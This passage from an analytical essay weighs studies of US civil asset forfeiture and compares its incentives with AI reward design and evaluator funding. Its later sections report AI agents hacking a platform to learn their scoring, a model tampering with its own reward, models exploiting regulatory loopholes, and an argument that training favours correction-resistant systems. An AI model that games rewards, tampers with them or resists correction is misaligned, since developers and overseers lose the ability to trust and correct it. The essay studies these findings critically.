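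The Act also changed bail and sentencing nationwide, which could distort the comparison if those changes had more effect in states with strict forfeiture laws. To check for this, the economists controlled for each state's imprisonment rate, its share of federal prosecutions and its history of riots, and got similar results. They also assigned invented retention shares to Canadian provinces, which had no such forfeiture laws, and found almost no effects.

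But the evidence from Canada can't rule out an event that affected only a few American states. Texas, one of the main comparison states, went into a deep slump when oil prices collapsed in 1986. If the slump increased theft in Texas, crime in California and New York would have appeared to fall by comparison. The economists also found that house prices rose more in the exposed states and took this as a sign that crime had really fallen, but the slump in Texas could have produced that difference too. Leaving Texas out of the sample would be a simple test.

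This matters more because the 591 counties amount to fewer than 591 independent cases. Counties in the same state shared a forfeiture law, and many shared the same economic troubles. The economists allowed for similarities within each county over time but not between counties in the same state, so they probably understated the uncertainty. When they gave large counties more weight, the fall in total crime was 10% and no longer statistically significant, though the fall in property crime was still significant.

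They also found that road deaths rose by 18% to 23% in the exposed states, or about three to eight extra deaths per county each year. They suspect that police had moved from traffic enforcement to drugs, but they had no data on patrols. The estimate is surprisingly large. In Oregon, according to research they cite, a 35% cut in state highway patrols led to only 10% to 20% more road injuries and deaths, so police in the exposed states would have had to give up a great deal of traffic work to cause a larger increase. If something else explains part of the rise in deaths, it may also explain part of the fall in crime.

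Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2021) kept the 17% figure in the journal version's abstract but left out the results on drug arrests and road deaths. Defenders who cite the fall in crime should also cite the other two results, since all three come from the same comparison of states.

### Later studies that found no benefit

In two studies published by the Institute for Justice, Brian Kelly of Seattle University looked for benefits in more recent data and found almost none. In the first, from 2019, he combined more than a decade of equitable sharing records with local data on crime and drug use. Departments that received more money didn't solve meaningfully more crimes, and drug use didn't fall. But when local unemployment rose by one percentage point, seizures rose by 9%.

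The second study, from 2021, added forfeitures under state law in Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota between 2005 and 2013. Kelly compared each department's forfeiture income with the proportion of serious crimes it solved the following year. An extra $1,000 per officer was associated with about one more solved crime per 1,000 reported, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kelly also found no link between forfeiture and any of four measures of drug use.

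Kelly calls the effect on solved crimes tiny, but the sum of money was also small. If an officer costs about $100,000 a year, an extra $1,000 per officer is a 1% increase in resources. Police in the sample solved 233 of every 1,000 crimes, so even if solved crimes rose in proportion to spending, police would solve only about two more per 1,000. The study can therefore rule out unusually high returns from forfeiture money, but it can't show that the money does less good than other police funding.

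One result supports the critics more directly. An extra $1,000 per officer was associated with seven fewer solved cases per 1,000 violent crimes, or four fewer when Kelly included federal money. We would expect this if detectives were moving to drug cases. But the result was one of the few significant ones among many tests, so it needs to be replicated.

The link with unemployment was slightly larger in the second study, at 11% to 12%, though statistically weaker. It could mean that departments seize more when their budgets are tight, or that more people sell drugs when they lose their jobs. Kelly tried to account for the second possibility by including reported crime, but those figures don't cover drug dealing.

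In 2015 New Mexico ended civil forfeiture and stopped police from keeping the proceeds of criminal forfeiture. Kelly reports that the Institute for Justice compared the state with Colorado and Texas and found no meaningful increase in crime or decrease in arrest rates. This is good evidence against predictions of a crime wave but weaker evidence against a small effect, because one state's crime rate can move by several per cent in a year for many other reasons. Albuquerque, the state's largest city, also kept its vehicle forfeiture programme until 2018, so the reform took full effect later than 2015.

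Both the Institute and Cassella have a stake in the argument. Their evidence may still be sound, but independent researchers should repeat these studies, especially since a weak test tends to find no effect even when there is one.

### What would settle it

These findings could all be true. Kantor and colleagues studied the introduction of a large new reward in the 1980s and counted reported crimes. Kelly studied differences in forfeiture income two decades later, when police in all five of his states already kept most or all of what they forfeited, and looked at solved crimes and drug use. Forfeiture might have deterred some thieves at first, then stopped deterring them as they learned how rarely it happened to them. In that case, little deterrence would have remained for Kelly to detect or for New Mexico to lose. It is equally possible that the early fall in crime had nothing to do with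 forfeiture.

A better test would remove only the right to keep the money, whereas New Mexico removed the power to take property at the same time. Several states would need to send all proceeds to their general funds while leaving the rules for seizure alone, ideally in different years and in random order. They would also have to stop their police from collecting the same money through equitable sharing. If drug arrests fell while theft stayed level, the reward would have been producing arrests without reducing crime. If theft rose, defenders of the reward would have the evidence they now lack. Researchers would also have to record road deaths and unsolved violent crimes to find out what other police work the drug work had displaced.

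The federal government unintentionally ran a small version of this experiment when Attorney General Eric Holder ended almost all adoptions in 2015 and Jeff Sessions restored them in 2017. Payments from adoptions fell from $60 million in 2014 to $12 million in 2016, according to Kelly's figures. The loss should have mattered most in states whose laws gave police little of the proceeds, so economists could compare states, as Kantor and colleagues did, and check whether any effect reversed when the money returned. But joint investigations still paid local agencies $370 million in 2016. The pause removed so little of the total reward that economists might detect a change in how police spent their time, but probably not a change in crime.

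## What the comparison with AI shows and where it fails

AI researchers often compare AI systems with people and organisations that respond badly to incentives. None seems to have published a detailed analysis of the forfeiture case, but forfeiture might support two arguments that they have made using students, factories, corporations and regulated industries as examples.

The specification argument is that a capable AI system rewarded on a proxy will find ways to raise its score that its developers didn't want. The incentive argument is about organisations, and it is that AI companies, the groups that evaluate their systems, and governments may all start to serve the interests of whoever funds them, even if everyone involved means well.

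### Systems that pursue the score

DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and gives the everyday example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. Goodhart's law is the related tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once somebody pursues the proxy for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a story, probably invented, about a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, then huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight.

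Current AI systems sometimes behave similarly. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the scoring worked.

A proxy can also fail without anyone exploiting it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases much like those in a misbehaviour test. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A developer who looked only at the test could have mistaken the narrower training for a success.

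### Matching the parts

The forfeiture system has a counterpart for each part of the specification argument.

| Part | Forfeiture | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Legislature, acting for the public | Developer |
| Agent | Police department | Model |
| Reward | Dollars the department keeps | Training score |
| Patch | State limits on forfeiture | New rule or corrected score |
| Way round the patch | Transfer to the federal programme | Plan that obeys the new rule and still scores well |

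However, it isn't clear what the legislators who designed forfeiture wanted. If they meant to draw police towards drug work, as defenders say, then departments that moved officers to it did what the legislators intended. A state that limits forfeiture also has to contend with a second designer, Congress, which created equitable sharing on purpose. A department that transfers a seizure is accepting a federal offer, whereas a model that games a specification exploits a flaw that its developer didn't intend.

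The closest AI experiment involves patches of this kind. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules. They based 32 on real regulations with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes. They then trained a language model to write plans that scored well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, they added a rule against it and continued training.

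The trained model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed its first success but had little effect on how many loopholes it found. In longer runs, its plans often relied on the same trick but adopted the language of the new rules. Liu and his co-authors also list ten types of loophole from earlier research. In one, which closely resembles the use of equitable sharing, people facing several overlapping sets of rules comply with whichever suits them best.

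The training may have added less than these results suggest. Without it, the same model found 54% of the historical loopholes in an equal number of attempts. When the researchers moved the rules to invented worlds, the untrained model found 61% and the trained model found 52%. The model apparently had much of its ability to find loopholes before it was rewarded for finding them. The results also come from simulations in which another AI model judged the plans, and Liu and his co-authors treat them as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage.

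The scores in these simulations don't always measure what the rule-maker wants, either. In one about airline tickets, the model earned a point for every dollar a traveller saved. Its plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, which got around the airline's rules but was what the score rewarded. Forfeiture is closer to the specification argument, because legislators wrote both the reward and the limits.

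*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that training for high performance will favour systems that resist correction, because restrictions rule out some of the ways a system could score well. Police have a similar motive when they lobby against bills that would cut their forfeiture income, but they lobby openly, and legislators can still pass the bills. The paper is about systems that could undermine human control, sometimes before anyone tried to correct them, which has no close parallel in the history of forfeiture.

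### Which version of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for luck. Police who look for large amounts of cash will find traffickers, but also people like Stephen Lara who happen to be carrying their savings. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions no longer holds at extreme values. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when someone uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals breaks the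 link.

Forfeiture best fits the adversarial variant, particularly what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it. In simplified notation, an agent begins with its own goal *G*. When the regulator offers a reward for a measure *M*, the agent's goal becomes *G* + *M*. The police department in the invented example had this kind of mixed goal because it valued both public benefit and money.

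In a full cobra effect, the agent also finds a way to raise *M* that does nothing for the regulator's goal. Waiting for a trafficker's outbound car would be an example, but researchers haven't established how often police do this.

Forfeiture may not be an example of a Goodhart effect at all. Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, so the relationship must first have existed. Nobody seems to have shown that forfeiture income ever tracked success against crime. Congress offered the money to get more enforcement, which doesn't require the amount seized to be a good measure of anything.

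If forfeiture income is nevertheless treated as a proxy, the damage depends on how far it can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pursuing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. Forfeitures range from the typical small sum to the huge seizure at a single stop in Refugio. A department that chased revenue could organise its work around a few huge seizures with little connection to local crime. But this is only a reason for suspicion, because nobody has measured the gap between the value of a seizure and its public benefit.

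Kelly found that forfeiture income brought almost no benefit, which would be consistent with the weak law. He also found that departments with more forfeiture income solved fewer violent crimes, which would point to the strong law if other researchers can replicate it.

### Money and scores

Unlike a police department, which can spend forfeiture money on overtime and equipment, a model can't spend its training score. The training process uses the score to adjust the model's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and this works whether or not the model has information about the score.

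Suppose a state ranked its police departments by the value of what they seized but gave them none of the money. If the departments responded with pointless seizures, that would be a clear case of Goodhart's law. When departments keep the money, conflict of interest is a simpler explanation for such seizures, because the people who decide whether to seize property also benefit from seizing it. This conflict would exist even if crime could be measured perfectly.

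An agency that has such a conflict for long enough may come to treat the money as its purpose. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change, which sociologists call goal displacement, in officials who follow rules for their own sake and lose sight of what the rules were for. Peay, in *To Be Given to God*, similarly thinks forfeiture has "mutated" from a way to punish a specific wrong into a fundraising tool. He argues that when the government forfeits property for profit, the Constitution requires it to compensate the owner.

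Goal displacement describes the critics' complaint better than Goodhart's law does, but it is harder to prove than a conflict of interest. The law alone can create a conflict of interest, whereas goal displacement depends on what officials are trying to achieve. Miller and Selva's field study is still the best evidence of their aims.

### Officers and models

Police officers have values and legal duties that don't come from the forfeiture reward. An officer can decide it would be wrong to take a traveller's savings, whatever the department would earn. Legislators rely on this judgement, since no statute can cover every roadside stop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward an AI developer specifies to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. People fill the gaps in their contracts with law, custom and common sense, but developers can't assume an AI system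 will do the same.

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations the training didn't cover. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model in settings where it could earn reward through relatively harmless gaming, then gave it the chance to tamper with its own reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. Anthropic called the faulty reward "a perverse incentive", a phrase critics also use about forfeiture.

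But the effects of a bad incentive are harder to undo in a model than in a police department. In the invented example, the department went back to investigating burglaries once its share of the money fell. A model keeps what it has learned after the developers correct the reward, so they have to train it again to change its behaviour.

A trained model doesn't always make the choice that would earn the most reward, either. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained a model on programming problems, giving it 1 point for a correct solution, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining to answer. An agent maximizing its expected score would attempt any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. This model declined 97.5% of the time on one set of problems and every time on another set of 400.

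That probably lost it a lot of points. A differently trained version of the same model solved about 42% of the first set when the researchers forced it to answer everything. The reward reduced wrong answers but left the model almost useless. This makes it a good example of a badly specified reward, but not of rational self-interest, which is how economists usually explain the behaviour of police departments.

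Agarwal and colleagues take their framework from Gary Becker's economics of crime, but when they say that a model has an incentive, they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model is thinking about rewards. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, which makes the same comparison, asks readers to take it "operationally rather than psychologically". On that reading, forfeiture and AI training share a pattern in which rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The police evidence can't show how strong the pattern is in a model, or what else the model learns from training.

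### Who pays the overseers

These objections weaken the incentive argument much less. Like police departments, AI companies and their evaluators have staff and budgets, and the people who run them can see where the money comes from.

METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outside researchers. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

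A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that the investigation couldn't be called independent because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That dependence creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't mean the findings are wrong. METR published a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

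An evaluator in this position has a reason to be too lenient, while a police department that keeps what it seizes has a reason to be too aggressive. The closer parallel to forfeiture would be an auditor who earns a reward for every fault it finds. Agarwal and colleagues model an auditor like this, which checks the work of another AI system. Suppose it gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 5 for a false alarm and pays 1 for every check. If a fraction *p* of the answers are good, the average gain from a check is

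10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* − 1 = 9 − 15*p*.

The auditor gains from checking when *p* is below 0.6 and loses when it is above. The model therefore has a balance point at which 60% of answers are good and 40% are bad.

The penalty for a bad answer doesn't appear in this calculation, so a harsher penalty would lead to less frequent checks in equilibrium without changing the share of bad answers. Giving the auditor 20 points for each bad answer it catches would raise the share of good answers to 76%, which supports Becker and Stigler's case for rewarding enforcers. But the auditor would lose points by checking if every answer were good, so its reward depends on some misconduct continuing, just as forfeiture income depends on crime.

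Real behaviour may not settle at the balance point, which Agarwal and colleagues say isn't stable. They cite laboratory experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. They therefore adjusted the rewards repeatedly as they trained a pair of models, and cut wrong answers to programming problems by 52% compared with their best alternative. This worked because they could test whether a program was correct, but nobody has such a reliable test for whether a police department chose the right cases.

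An outside authority could correct a bad incentive, but only if it doesn't share in the reward. Counties that cut police budgets in response to seizures had a financial reason to let the seizures continue. A government that came to depend on tax revenue from AI companies might be just as reluctant to restrain them.

Some researchers argue that states and economies have served people's interests because they needed people to take part, and that AI could remove this need. Similarly, police who raise their own money depend less on the council that funds them. But forfeiture provides only a small part of most departments' budgets, and some counties take much of that money back. Forfeiture is therefore weak evidence about how a state would treat its citizens if it no longer needed their work at all.

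Organisations sometimes give up something valuable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model most involved and kept its own researchers from using it, according to a company statement quoted by commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This is some evidence that commercial pressure does not decide everything, but a company may also withdraw a model to protect its reputation, which is still self-interest. The DEA closed its airport search programme after public criticism, so outside pressure can work on police agencies as well.

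A commenter in the forum discussion *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?* thinks that this kind of pressure makes institutions much less dangerous than AI, and that institutions tend to be weak when they act against interests their members and the public share. That view may be too hopeful about forfeiture, which has survived decades of criticism, perhaps because most people never lose property to it.

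Forfeiture supports the incentive argument better than the specification argument. The studies of retention shares and equitable sharing are about how organisations decide to use their staff and powers, and AI companies and evaluators make the same kind of decision. Forfeiture can illustrate the specification argument by showing why closing one route to a reward may not be enough, but evidence about AI has to come from experiments on AI.

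### What one example can't show

Critics write about forfeiture because they think it went wrong, so this one example can't show how often incentives go wrong. Other comparisons in the AI literature have the same problem. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to show how a small force with better coordination can take over a civilisation. To judge how often such attempts succeed, a reader would also need to know how many small forces tried something similar and failed.

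Favourable examples have the same weakness. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue high employment and stable prices, and the Fed mostly does so within the law. Someone who began with this example could conclude that institutions follow simple goals quite well. DeepMind's collection of about 60 cases of specification gaming shows that the problem comes up in many kinds of AI system, but it contains only failures, so it can't give a failure rate. Anthropic's experiment does give a rate, because Anthropic also counted the trials in which the model did not tamper with its reward.

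To estimate how often paying public agencies by results distorts their work, researchers would have to list such schemes before knowing how they turned out, then count the failures. Even a good estimate would cover only agencies run by people, so it might not apply to AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the related question of which models would be informative at all about the most extreme form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing the wrong goal leads to human extinction. According to the paper, earlier work on Goodhart's law didn't directly address this question.

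Some AI researchers use human cases more modestly, as a source of ideas to test. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes hypotheses about reward hacking from criminology without claiming that machines are offenders. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* makes a similarly limited comparison between companies and misaligned AI. Forfeiture suggests at least one such experiment, in which researchers could give a model two overlapping sets of rules, tighten one, and measure how much of the model's activity moves to the other.
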